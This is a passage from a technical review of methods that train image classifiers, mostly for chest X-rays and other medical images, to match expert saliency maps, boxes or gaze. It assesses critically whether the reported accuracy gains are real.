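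Li and colleagues had already solved the threshold problem in 2018 for another step of their method, in which they erase the highlighted part of the image and check whether the network still recognises the object. They replaced the hard threshold $t$ with a steep sigmoid,

$$T(H)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(H-t)}},$$

where $b$ sets the steepness. With $t=0.5$ and $b=10$, a map value of 0.6 becomes 0.73 and 0.61 becomes 0.75. The result is still close to black and white for values far from the threshold, but every small change in the map now has an effect.

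The first version of the outside-share penalty had the same flaw. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, May 2026) set the most salient half of the map to 1 and the rest to 0 before calculating the share, so its formula only counted cells and had no gradient. The October version keeps the actual values above the threshold, which do have a gradient. In the example above, the penalty falls if the 0.6 outside the box shrinks or the 0.9 inside it grows. But the penalty still jumps at the threshold. Reducing the outside value from 0.6 to 0.49 cuts the penalty from 0.4 to 0, and the penalty then doesn't push the value any lower.

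### Several findings in one X-ray

A chest X-ray may show both an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung. If researchers merged the radiologist's boxes into one region, the map for "enlarged heart" could highlight the fluid without penalty. The network would have learned to use one disease as evidence for another, a shortcut that fails in patients who have only one of the two.

Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding present and compare it only with that finding's boxes. They treat several boxes for the same finding as one region. Separate maps still can't distinguish two findings in the same place, because their boxes overlap.

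The 14 findings in their data also differ in frequency, and a simple average would let the common ones dominate. So they average the penalties within each finding first, and then across findings:

$$L_{map}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}\ell_{i,c}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of findings with at least one annotated image, $n_c$ is the number of annotated images for finding $c$, and $\ell_{i,c}$ is the penalty for image $i$ and finding $c$. Suppose a batch has ten images of a common finding, each with a penalty of 0.2, and one image of a rare finding with a penalty of 0.8. A simple average over images gives 0.25, because the rare finding has little weight. Averaging within each finding and then across findings gives 0.5.

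Images without a finding have no boxes, so they add nothing to the map loss. Most of the images are of this kind. In the test set, 1,060 of the 1,500 images show none of the 14 findings, and the training set has a similar mix. If a hospital's marker predicts that a patient is healthy, the map loss does not directly discourage the network from using the marker on a healthy patient's X-ray.

Very small findings are also a problem because the comparison happens on the coarse grid of the feature maps. Faruqui and Dubey found that training helped least where a box was much smaller than one grid cell.

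### Penalising the gradient at each pixel

An older approach avoids the coarse grid by working on the image itself. It uses the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a single pixel changed slightly. Ross and colleagues used it in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For an image with pixels $x_d$ and class probabilities $\hat p_k$, their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_d\Big(M_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat p_k\Big)^2,$$

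where $M_d$ is 1 for pixels that the annotator marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others. They usually set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which made the penalty about as large as the classification loss.

Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients in relevant places instead, but nobody knows how large those should be. If a network is highly confident in its answer, a slight change to even the most important pixel may rightly have almost no effect. Ross and colleagues also chose to penalise irrelevant pixels rather than delete them, because annotators make mistakes and the network can still use a penalised feature if necessary.

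Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, applied the idea to tumours and other structures in medical scans. Their mask covers everything outside the outlined region. In the version they tested, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1-R)\Big\rVert_2,$$

where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ are the network's outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy", and $R$ is 1 inside the outline. A simpler version uses $\hat y_1$ alone. Simpson and colleagues preferred the difference because a pixel that raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the diagnosis. Their formula handles only two classes, while that of Ross and colleagues handles any number.

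With two classes, the methods are closer than they look. Take $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ to be logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, as Viviano and colleagues do when they compare the two penalties. The sum of the log probabilities then has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(\log\hat p_0+\log\hat p_1\big)=(1-2\hat p_1)\,\frac{\partial(\hat y_1-\hat y_0)}{\partial x}.$$

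Both methods therefore penalise the same gradient, but *Right for the Right Reasons* first multiplies it by $1-2\hat p_1$. This factor is zero at a probability of 0.5, so the penalty vanishes there. At 0.9 the factor is −0.8, or 0.64 after squaring. The penalty thus has the most effect on confident predictions, whereas GradMask treats confident and undecided predictions alike. This seems to be an advantage of GradMask, because a small shortcut could most easily change the answer in an undecided case.

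A similar choice arises with Grad-CAM, which can start from any score. In their May study, Faruqui and Dubey trained networks on seven chest diseases, one disease at a time, and compared seven scores. The disease's logit alone produced the worst maps, which fits Simpson and colleagues' reasoning. Scores based on the difference between the two classes produced better maps. Of these, the squared difference of logits was the most consistent, and differences of probabilities were less consistent.

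The ranking among the differences is harder to believe. The gradient of $\hat p_1-\hat p_0$ is the gradient of $\hat y_1-\hat y_0$ multiplied by $2\hat p_0\hat p_1$, which is positive and the same for every cell of the map, so rescaling the map from 0 to 1 cancels it. Probabilities and logits should therefore give practically the same map and the same loss, and the difference Faruqui and Dubey measured may be rounding error or chance variation between training runs. Squaring changes the map only when the network favours the wrong class, because it then reverses the sign of the gradient.

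All these penalties share a limitation of gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. If a hospital's marker is bright enough to have its full effect on the output, making it slightly brighter or darker may change nothing, so the gradient there is near zero even though removing the marker would change the answer. Ross and colleagues also point out that shrinking all the gradients can help a network generalise, even though this amounts to setting $M_d$ to 1 for every pixel, which gives the network no information from the annotation. An improvement after training with an expert's mask could therefore be partly due to smaller gradients rather than the expert's knowledge.

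For a simple enough model, the choice of saliency method hardly matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compares five methods on a toy problem with a single known shortcut. The penalties are multiples of one another, so they all lead to the same solution once the researcher adjusts each penalty's weight. The methods are not guaranteed to be equivalent in this way for deep networks.

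### Training attention inside transformers

Transformers compute attention as part of every prediction, so researchers can also apply a map loss to the attention itself. *Dwarf* (Luo, Pahud de Mortanges et al., 2024) does this with a vision-language model for chest X-rays. The model receives an X-ray and a disease name, and its cross-attention weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to the result for that disease. These weights provide a separate map for each disease without computing gradients.

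Luo and colleagues found these weights hard to train directly, partly because they don't stay between 0 and 1. They added a small module for each disease, called an expert head, to convert the raw attention into a map they could compare with radiologists' annotations. They train on one disease at a time. The heads initially pass the attention through unchanged, because heads with random starting values tended to highlight the same area in every image.

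They compare the maps using a modified Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to intersection over union. Leaving out small constants, it is

$$\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|+(w-1)\,F},$$

where $X$ is the predicted region, $Y$ the annotated one, $F$ the number of highlighted cells outside $Y$, and $w$ the extra weight on those cells. If both regions have four cells and share two, the ordinary score ($w=1$) is $4/8=0.5$. With $w=3$ it drops to $4/12=0.33$. Training has to raise this score, so the loss must be its negative or one minus it.

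With seven common findings, using the heads instead of training the attention directly raised the overlap from 0.23 to 0.36, but the AUC only from 0.866 to 0.873. A likely reason for the difference is that a head can learn to mark better regions while the attention beneath it stays much the same. The radiologist then sees a better map, but the evidence behind the prediction has changed less.

On three datasets, Luo and colleagues also compared the full method with a model fine-tuned using a map loss similar to that of Li and colleagues. The full method's AUC was higher by 0.010 to 0.015.

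*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* trains a transformer's own attention without adding a module. Its author, Ethan Knights, trained two student copies of a vision transformer, with the frozen original as their teacher. One student learned from maps of where people had looked in each photograph. The other received the same maps shuffled, so that each photograph was paired with a different photograph's map. The dataset approximates eye movements with mouse activity, so the maps are somewhat less precise than an eye tracker's.

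Knights combined the attention from all 12 blocks into one map per image using a method called attention rollout, and trained each student to minimise

$$L=L_{distill}+\lambda L_{KL},\qquad\lambda=1.$$

$L_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's map and the human map, which is zero when the two distribute their weight identically. $L_{distill}$ is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's final image features, from which the last layer calculates the class.

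The student trained on correct maps came closer to human attention than both the teacher and the student trained on shuffled maps on all five of Knights's measures. Human viewers looked more at people and animals than at objects, by 0.077 on Knights's scale. This preference was 0.021 for the teacher, 0.025 for the shuffled student and 0.029 for the student with correct maps. But shuffled maps alone produced about half of the gain over the teacher, perhaps because a network can learn even from mismatched maps that people tend to look near the centre.

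Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary photographs, on artificially corrupted ones, or on a separate collection with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Training in this way was likely to preserve accuracy and unlikely to improve it, because the objective contains no class labels and $L_{distill}$ penalises any departure from the summary that produced the teacher's answers. Knights presents the result as human-like attention gained without losing accuracy. It also shows that a transformer's attention map can change quite independently of its predictions, which counts against the hope that a better map will bring better predictions.

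Knights repeated the procedure on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of attention. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights concludes that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that training could adjust safely. That may be right, but agreement with the human maps fell even though the loss directly rewarded it, which suggests that the training went wrong. Faruqui and Dubey changed the Grad-CAM maps of EfficientNet-B1, another convolutional network, without this problem.

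### Radiologists' gaze

Eye tracking can also capture an expert's attention during normal work, without requiring the expert to draw anything. *Gaze-Guided Class Activation Mapping* (Zhu, Salcudean and Rohling, 2022) used a public set of 1,083 chest X-rays with recordings of a radiologist's gaze. The images are split evenly between normal, pneumonia and enlarged heart. Zhu and colleagues turned each recording into a heat map by counting where the gaze fell and blurring the result.

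They avoided second derivatives by using class activation mapping, whose weights aren't gradients. If $\Omega_Y(p)$ is the activation map for the image's true class $Y$, and $\Psi(p)$ is the gaze map on the same grid of $N$ cells, the map loss is

$$L_{map}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p\Big(\text{sigmoid}\big(a\,\Omega_Y(p)\big)-\Psi(p)\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ is a positive number that the network learns. The maps for the other classes are left free, since a radiologist who is looking at an enlarged heart says little about where pneumonia would be.

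Zhu and colleagues argue that this needn't interfere with classification, because the class score depends only on the average of the activation map. Four cells with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same score as four cells with the value 1, so training can rearrange the evidence without changing the score. The sigmoid complicates this because it turns an activation of 0 into 0.5, so the activation has to be strongly negative to match a gaze value of 0. The loss therefore trains the network to produce evidence against the disease wherever the radiologist didn't look, even though there may be no evidence there.

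Zhu and colleagues let the network learn the weights for the gaze maps and the labels during training. They chose starting values that put nearly all the emphasis on the gaze maps, and the labels then gained influence.

Over five training runs each, the median AUC rose from 0.721 to 0.776 for ResNet-50 and from 0.723 to 0.801 for EfficientNetV2. These are large gains for a map loss, but the test set had only about 217 images. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each network, and the gaze-guided networks had two extra settings to tune, which gave the researchers more chances to find a good combination for those networks.

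Unlike lesion boxes, gaze data exists for healthy patients too, but it is much less precise. The tracker's error was about one degree of visual angle, or 100 to 400 pixels on X-rays about 2,500 pixels wide. Radiologists also look at many places to rule a disease out, so a gaze map mixes the evidence for a diagnosis with everything else they checked.

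## Accuracy on new images from the same dataset

Researchers report accuracy gains from two kinds of experiment with corrected maps. In the first, a person corrects the map for a test image and the network classifies that image again. In the second, people correct the maps for training images, and researchers retrain the network with the corrected maps and test it on images whose maps nobody has corrected. Only the second kind can show that the network has learned from the corrections.

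### Correcting the map for the test image itself

Mitsuhara and colleagues edited the maps of 1,000 misclassified ImageNet photographs, which corrected 16.8% of the predictions. The gain in overall accuracy would be smaller, because the test included only photographs the network had got wrong. If a classifier gets 20% of photographs wrong and edits correct 16.8% of those, its error rate falls to about 16.6%. The test also couldn't show how often the same kind of edit would spoil a correct prediction. The editors had to know the right class to decide what to highlight, and a person who knows the right classes could correct every error by entering them directly.

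For most of the 168 rescued photographs, the edit probably decided between classes that the network already ranked highly, such as two objects in the same photograph. The right class was among the network's top five for 810 of the 1,000 photographs before editing and for 842 afterwards. Unless editing also pushed many right classes out of the top five, only a few dozen of the rescued photographs can have started with the right class outside it.

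Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Reliable Oral Cancer Classifier with Attention Mechanism and Expert Knowledge*, edited the maps for all 2,040 photographs in a dataset of mouth images. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a network on the other four and tests it on that one. Accuracy rose from 0.877 with the network's own maps to 0.903 with the edited ones, or about 53 more photographs classified correctly. The share of suspicious mouths identified correctly rose from 0.868 to 0.898, and the share of normal or benign ones from 0.886 to 0.908.

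The experts made these edits on the validation photographs, so the expected accuracy on a new patient's unedited photograph is still 0.877. This figure is probably a little high, because Song and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the validation photographs. Adding the attention branch to an ordinary network, without expert input, had already raised accuracy from 0.846 to 0.875, slightly more than the editing did.

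An edit to the map can also reveal the expert's diagnosis. The outlines that guided the editing already separated suspicious lesions from normal or benign tissue. The dataset's labels also seem to come from specialists' readings, so the specialists were right almost by definition when measured against them. Passing their knowledge through the map lowered the accuracy to 90.3%.

*TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example of how a map can give away the answer. Its system compares two images and writes a sentence about what changed. All the visual information has to pass through a single attention layer, the transformer attention bottleneck (TAB), before it reaches the part that writes the sentence. If the layer gives every image patch a weight of zero, no visual information gets through.

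When the model wrote a wrong sentence about a pair of images, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues replaced its attention map with a correct one. The correct map put all the weight on the patch that covered most of the changed object, or was zero everywhere if nothing had changed. On computer-generated scenes, this raised the accuracy of deciding whether anything had changed to 100%, from 94.3% for changed pairs and 99.4% for unchanged pairs. But a separate test confirmed that a map of zeros produces the sentence "there is no change" for any pair of images, so the correct map for an unchanged pair completely determines the answer.

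Naming the changed object is a better test because the map gives the object's location but not its name. On real photographs, correcting the attention raised naming accuracy from 88.9% to 91.5%, fixing about 23% of the naming errors. In the other 77%, the name was still wrong even though the attention was in the right place. Similarly, on ImageNet, five out of six predictions stayed wrong after editing.

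Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues started with a system whose generated sentences did not change when they edited its ordinary attention, because information could reach the output by other routes. For edits to work, they had to reduce 12 attention heads to one and remove a connection that carried features around the attention layer. Even a perfect map from an expert can therefore have no effect on a network with a less restrictive design.

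In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) let doctors steer a network called CSR by drawing boxes instead of redrawing a map. CSR compares every patch of an X-ray with stored examples of findings such as lung opacity. It keeps the highest similarity for each example and classifies the X-ray from those scores. A doctor can draw positive boxes around areas that matter and negative boxes around areas to ignore. Similarities inside positive boxes keep their full value, those inside negative boxes become zero, and those elsewhere shrink to a fifth. If a harmless shadow outside the boxes has a similarity of 0.8 to some finding and a patch inside a positive box has a similarity of 0.5 to the same finding, the shadow's similarity drops to 0.16 and the patch determines the score. The doctor can also reject a finding, which sets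 all its scores to zero.

Huy and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays for tuberculosis and asked for human input only when the probabilities of the top two classes differed by less than 0.3. The measure is the F1 score averaged equally over the classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Human input | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4 |
| Boxes from a non-expert | 94.5 |
| Boxes from a medical student | 94.7 |
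| The dataset's own tuberculosis boxes | 94.9 |
| Findings rejected by a medical student | 95.1 |
| Student's boxes and rejections together | 94.9 |

With only one student and one non-expert, differences of a few tenths are weak evidence about the value of training. The result for the dataset's own boxes is stronger evidence, because those boxes mark tuberculosis and showing one to the network nearly gives it the diagnosis, yet this added only half a point. Rejecting a finding added slightly more, perhaps because it gives the network a medical judgement instead of a place to look.

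### What a fair test of retraining requires

Part of any gain from retraining may come from the extra training itself, especially if the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) again or selected hard images. To isolate the effect of the map loss, researchers need to give a second copy of the network the same extra training, from the same starting parameters and on the same images and labels, but with the weight of the map loss set to zero. Mitsuhara and colleagues compare their fine-tuned networks only with the networks before fine-tuning, so the gains they report include any effect of the extra training.

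The extra training also has to match in more than length. Figueroa, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable deep learning approach for oral cancer classification*, trained a network in two stages on photographs of the mouth. The network made 55 passes through the training images using labels alone, then five more using a version of Li and colleagues' method, which penalises poor Grad-CAM maps using boxes drawn by specialists. Accuracy on test images was 83.81% after the first stage and 84.84% after the second. These percentages suggest a test set of about 490 photographs, so the network classified about five more correctly after the second stage.

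To match the total training time, Figueroa and colleagues also gave networks trained on labels alone five extra passes, and compared these networks' maps with those of the corrected network. They did not compare accuracy, and the extra passes would have been a poor control for it, because five passes at such a low learning rate can hardly change a network. The rate in the label-only training fell tenfold every 13 passes and had reached 0.00000003 by the end, while the second stage with the boxes used 0.0001, more than 3,000 times as much.

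Even with a perfect control, accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data can't show whether a correction removed a shortcut. Suppose a network diagnoses 85% of patients correctly from their lungs alone, and 90% when it also uses a hospital's marker. A correction that made it ignore the marker would lower its accuracy on that hospital's X-rays by five percentage points but make it more useful elsewhere. If accuracy stays the same, the correction may have done nothing or may have replaced the shortcut with better evidence. Even if accuracy rises, the network may still be using the marker.

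Huy and colleagues may have seen such a loss. At their request, a doctor reviewed CSR's 1,400 stored examples and discarded 14 as irrelevant, including some that had been chosen for areas that show no disease. The network's strongest evidence for tuberculosis was then inside the annotated box 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%, but the F1 score fell from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that shortcuts had contributed to the original score, which is plausible, though a change of 0.4 could also be chance.

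### Retraining attention branch networks

The table below shows the retraining results of Mitsuhara and colleagues, with their ImageNet error rates converted to accuracies. Rows with several numbers give results for versions built on ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers. The last column converts each gain into a number of test images, based on ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per class and the bird dataset's roughly 3,000 test photographs.

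| Experiment | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Extra images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 hard classes | 91.6 / 92.4 / 88.8 | 93.8 / 92.6 / 89.2 | 11 / 1 / 2 of 500 |
| ImageNet, 100 hard classes (152 layers) | 68.84 | 69.12 | 14 of 5,000 |
| Birds, trained from scratch | 32.38 / 30.99 / 31.68 | 36.96 / 38.15 / 37.42 | about 139 / 217 / 174 |
| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | 63.57 / 68.25 / 71.68 | 64.72 / 69.27 / 72.07 | about 35 / 31 / 12 |
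| Retinal photographs | 95.33 / 96.88 / 97.22 | 96.88 / 97.23 / 99.17 | about 3 / 1 / 4 of 201 |

After fine-tuning on tens of thousands of edited maps, the network's error rate on the 100 ImageNet classes fell from 31.16% to 30.88%, which means it got 14 more of the 5,000 photographs right. Two networks with the same true accuracy could easily differ by that much. If exactly one of the two is right on 200 of the photographs, and chance decides which one, their totals typically differ by $\sqrt{200}\approx14$.

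The bird results are much stronger. For networks trained from scratch, fine-tuning with the maps from the Bubbles game added between 4.6 and 7.2 percentage points to accuracy. The choice of test photographs can't explain gains this large, though part of them could come from the extra training. The original table's caption labels the figures as errors, but the text treats them as accuracies, which must be right because pretraining raises the figure for a plain ResNet50 from 28% to 69%.

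With pretraining, the gains shrank to between 0.4 and 1.2 points. The maps mark the details that separate similar birds, which a network trained from scratch must otherwise learn from a small set of bird photographs. A pretrained network already has features for heads, bills and patches of colour, so the maps add less. Pretraining helps a developer far more than the maps do. It raised the accuracy of a plain ResNet50 by about 41 points without any bird maps, and almost every medical classifier can start from a pretrained network.

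The retinal results look impressive as percentages, especially the rise from 97.22% to 99.17%. But there are only 201 photographs, so the gain amounts to about four. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with another sample of the same size. For the starting accuracy it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9722\times0.0278}{201}}\approx0.012,$$

or about 1.2 points. Because both networks classified the same photographs, it is fairer to look only at those on which they differ. In the most favourable case, the corrected network got four more right and none newly wrong. If the two networks were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same network one time in eight, like four tosses of a coin landing the same way.

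The gain in accuracy also didn't match the improvement in the maps. The average squared difference between the network's maps and the lesion outlines fell by 0.038 for both the 34-layer and 50-layer networks. But on average, the 34-layer network classified less than one more photograph correctly, while the 50-layer network classified about four more. These results don't support a link between better maps and higher accuracy, though there are too few photographs to rule one out. AlexNet, an older and weaker design, had the largest gain, from 93.11% to 96.78%, or about seven photographs.

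A larger test of attention branch networks comes from Tsuji, Hirata and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of chest X-ray images by incorporation of medical domain knowledge*. They added a penalty that they call an operation branch:

$$L_{ope}=\lambda\,\lVert M\odot W\rVert,$$

where $M$ is the attention map, $W$ is 1 outside the lungs and heart and 0 inside, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The penalty is zero when all the attention falls on the lungs and heart. It needs no diagnosis from a radiologist, because every patient has the same organs. For most images, Tsuji and colleagues drew the regions with a separate network trained to outline organs. For two of the three datasets, they also made masks by hand under a doctor's direction.

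On 3,032 X-rays from Teikyo University Hospital, the AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 with or without the penalty. On the public ChestX-ray14 collection of 112,120 X-rays, the average AUC over 14 diseases fell with the penalty from 0.788 to 0.786 or 0.787 for a network based on ResNet50, and from 0.792 to 0.789 or 0.790 for one based on DenseNet121.

The only hint of a gain came from the smallest dataset, with 1,069 patients at Tokushima University Hospital. The networks had to detect heart failure and high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries, and measurements from a catheter in the heart served as the correct answers. With the best of the three kinds of mask, the AUC was 0.70 or 0.71, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the attention branch network without a penalty. However, the results varied by 0.03 to 0.06 from one tenth of the data to another, and choosing the best of three masks favours the penalty.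 A true gain of 0.01 is possible but would be hard to detect with so few patients.

Tsuji and colleagues also checked the networks' Grad-CAM maps, which the penalty on the attention map doesn't train directly. For heart failure with DenseNet121, the share of saliency inside the lungs and heart rose from 0.56 to 0.90 with the hand-made masks, but the AUC stayed at 0.70. With ResNet50, the map got worse (the share fell from 0.73 to 0.66), but the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.68. They calculated these shares only for patients whose disease the network detected.

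### Retraining with penalties on saliency maps

Kadir and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their skin lesion classifier on labels alone, a control that is often missing. That copy reached an accuracy of 0.74. A copy trained on both labels and simulated feedback about its maps reached 0.64, and the overlap between its maps and the marked skin features rose only from 0.106 to 0.127. Both copies had an average sensitivity of 0.70, where a class's sensitivity is the share of its cases that the network identifies. They therefore conclude that the feedback improved the maps while preserving classification performance.

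The individual classes changed more than the average did. Sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.59 for ordinary moles, but rose from 0.74 to 0.78 for melanomas and from 0.61 to 0.72 for benign keratoses (harmless growths). In 1,000 patients with the dataset's original mix of cases, the copy with map feedback would misclassify about 122 more moles and recognise about seven more melanomas and seven more keratoses. Some clinics might accept that exchange, but they could probably get a similar one without correcting any maps, by lowering the threshold for calling a mole suspicious.

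The test data need checking for overlap with the fine-tuning data. Kadir and colleagues duplicated images at random until each class had 1,951, and their description suggests that they did this before setting aside test images. If so, nearly every melanoma and keratosis image in the test set would also have been in the fine-tuning data, and the network could have memorised it.

The test set probably kept the original class mix, with duplication affecting only the fine-tuning images. If the test set had equal numbers of each class, accuracy would equal average sensitivity, which is 0.70. The original dataset had 1,951 moles, 437 melanomas and 172 keratoses. Weighting the three sensitivities by those numbers gives an accuracy of 0.74 for the label-only copy and 0.63 for the copy with map feedback, almost exactly the reported values. The test set would then contain at most a few dozen keratoses,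 so the apparent gain for that class is based on very few patients.

In a second experiment, Kadir and colleagues supplied the feedback in 20 batches of 238 images. The final accuracy was 0.76 with map feedback and 0.72 without it, whereas in the first experiment accuracy was ten points lower with map feedback. Neither difference is likely to be a reliable effect of the maps.

Faruqui and Dubey's October 2026 study used far more data, with 12,000 training and 1,500 test X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection with boxes drawn by radiologists. They trained each network for the same number of passes with and without the map loss, so extra training can't explain the differences. The table shows the results without the map loss and with it at full weight. Micro-F1 pools the network's decisions on all 14 findings. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks X-rays with a finding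 above those without it, and counts each finding equally.

| Network | Share of saliency inside boxes | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

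Mean average precision rose by 0.034 to 0.069 for three of the four networks, a clearer improvement than in micro-F1. A few rare findings could explain this, since a finding with a handful of test cases counts as much as a common one. Repeated training runs would settle the question, but Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once.

They trained each network with ten weights on the map loss, from 0.1 to 1.0. Micro-F1 varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 across these weights, which is as large as most of the changes in the table and gives some idea of how much chance could contribute. But the maps improved sharply at the smallest weight. For EfficientNet-B1, a weight of 0.1 raised the share inside the boxes to 0.553.

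ViT-B/32 shows the same kind of trade-off as the skin lesion classifier. With the map loss at full weight, it detected 69% of the findings present, up from 59%, but the share of its reported findings that were correct fell from 68% to 56%.

Exact-match accuracy is almost useless for judging these networks. It counts an X-ray as correct only if the network classifies all 14 findings correctly. Since 1,060 of the 1,500 test X-rays have none of them, a network that never predicted a finding would score 70.7%. ViT-B/16 scored 71.5% without the map loss and 73.6% with it. Faruqui and Dubey also used exact-match accuracy on the validation data to choose which version of each network to keep, which may have added to the variation in the other measures.

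Their May 2026 study of the same collection covered one finding at a time and included many more training runs. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 copies of DenseNet-121 on equal numbers of X-rays with and without the finding, and set the weight of the map loss to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As the weight increased, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean gradually fell and the results became more spread out, so most networks were unaffected and a minority got noticeably worse. A developer who corrects the maps of a single network can't know in advance which group it will fall into, and the median is of little use for judging that risk.

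The count of 224 includes a version trained on labels alone, which the weight of the map loss does not affect. If Faruqui and Dubey retrained that version for each of the four weights, they have four networks per finding that differ only by chance. The spread among those four would show how large a difference has to be before anyone should attribute it to the maps.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also found that the maps improved much more than the outputs when they trained TAB with a loss on its attention. Without the loss, the attention pointed to the changed object in 32% of the changed pairs of photographs. With it, the figure was 98%. The sentences, scored by how close their meaning was to the correct ones, improved from 96.2 to 96.6 out of 100. The sentences had little room to improve, but a map can become far more accurate without much benefit to the output, even when it controls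 all the visual information that reaches the output, as TAB's attention does.

### Learning from very few images

A map loss improves accuracy most clearly when the network has very little training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on one, five, ten or fifty of their photographs of each sex, all with hand-drawn masks. They repeated each test with ten random selections and compared GRADIA with the same network trained on the same photographs without the masks.

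| Examples per class | Gain in AUC from the masks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1.9% |

Extra images can't explain the improvement, because the comparison network was trained on the same examples. The ten repetitions also make chance a much less likely explanation than in most of the other studies. An attention branch network trained with the same masks improved too, but by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the attention branch's additional parameters, which can't be trained well on a few images.

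It makes sense that masks help most when there are few examples. Given one photograph of a man on a bicycle and one of a woman in a kitchen, a network can't determine from the labels whether to separate men from women or bicycles from kitchens. A mask marking each person excludes the background immediately. With fifty photographs each of men and women, some women will be on bicycles and some men in kitchens, so the labels alone begin to provide the same information.

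The masks made hardly any difference once the network had trained on 3,500 photographs. In Gao and colleagues' larger experiment, which compared ways of choosing images to correct, accuracy was 82.13% without masks and at most 82.93% with them, a difference of six photographs out of 750. This matches the bird results, where corrected maps helped networks trained from scratch far more than pretrained ones.

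The few-example results are relevant to rare diseases, for which a hospital may have only a handful of confirmed cases. Drawing masks is worthwhile only if it improves the network more than if doctors spent the same hours finding and labelling new cases, and the shrinking gains suggest that any advantage fades quickly as cases accumulate. A hospital with several thousand unlabelled scans would probably do better to label some of them first, whereas one with five examples may have no more to find.

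## Comparisons of which images to correct

Experts have time to redraw only some of a network's maps, so researchers must choose which images to show them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of methods for correcting a model's explanations, recommends asking for such detailed annotation only where needed, for instance where labels alone don't provide enough information. Mitsuhara and colleagues chose the training images that their network had misclassified. This rule is easy to apply, but it can miss images that the network classifies correctly for the wrong reason, and some of the network's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

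### The case for starting with errors

A program can find a network's errors by comparing its outputs with the labels, but finding bad maps takes a person. When Gao and colleagues collected corrections for GRADIA, their network had misclassified 119 of the 750 photographs they used. An annotator correcting only errors would need to inspect just those 119, whereas one looking for bad maps would have to inspect all 750.

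The images a network misclassifies may also be those on which a shortcut fails. Suppose 90% of the X-rays with a certain marker show pneumonia, and the network relies on the marker to diagnose it. It will be right about those X-rays and wrong about the other 10%, which have the marker but show no pneumonia. If a radiologist erases the marker from the maps for the misclassified X-rays, both the labels and the corrected maps will discourage the network from relying on it.

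The rule works less well when the shortcut nearly always agrees with the label. In Ross and colleagues' test with grey squares, every training image contained the shortcut, but the ordinary network misclassified only about 0.4% of them. An expert who corrected only errors would have seen very few of these images.

A corrected map is also less necessary for a misclassified image, because the classification loss already penalizes the error. But if the network gives the correct class a probability of 99% because of a hospital's marker in the image, that loss is only 0.01. The label then has almost no further effect, and only a corrected map can discourage the network from using the marker.

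*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) therefore uses the opposite rule. When a prediction is wrong, the user corrects only the label. The user corrects the explanation only when the prediction is right for the wrong reasons. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) does the same with deep networks and calls this case its method's main target.

Part of the disagreement comes from the setting. Both papers use active learning, in which images start without labels and an algorithm chooses which ones people should label. The correct label for a misclassified image is therefore new information, whereas Mitsuhara and colleagues had labels for all their training images from the start. But both papers also assume that if a prediction is wrong, its explanation is wrong too, which is often false.

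### Right answers with bad maps and wrong answers with good ones

Gao and colleagues sort images by whether the prediction is accurate and whether the map is reasonable. An annotator checks whether the highlighted area of each map contains the details needed to classify the person as a man or a woman, and whether it also contains unnecessary details. A map is reasonable only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The table gives an example of each combination and the number of the 750 photographs that fall into it. These numbers follow from the sizes of the groups that Gao and colleagues later used for training.

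| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate prediction** | Only the person is highlighted (455) | A bicycle is highlighted instead of the man riding it (176) |
| **Inaccurate prediction** | A man's beard is highlighted, but the output is "woman" (63) | A horse is highlighted, and the output is wrong (56) |

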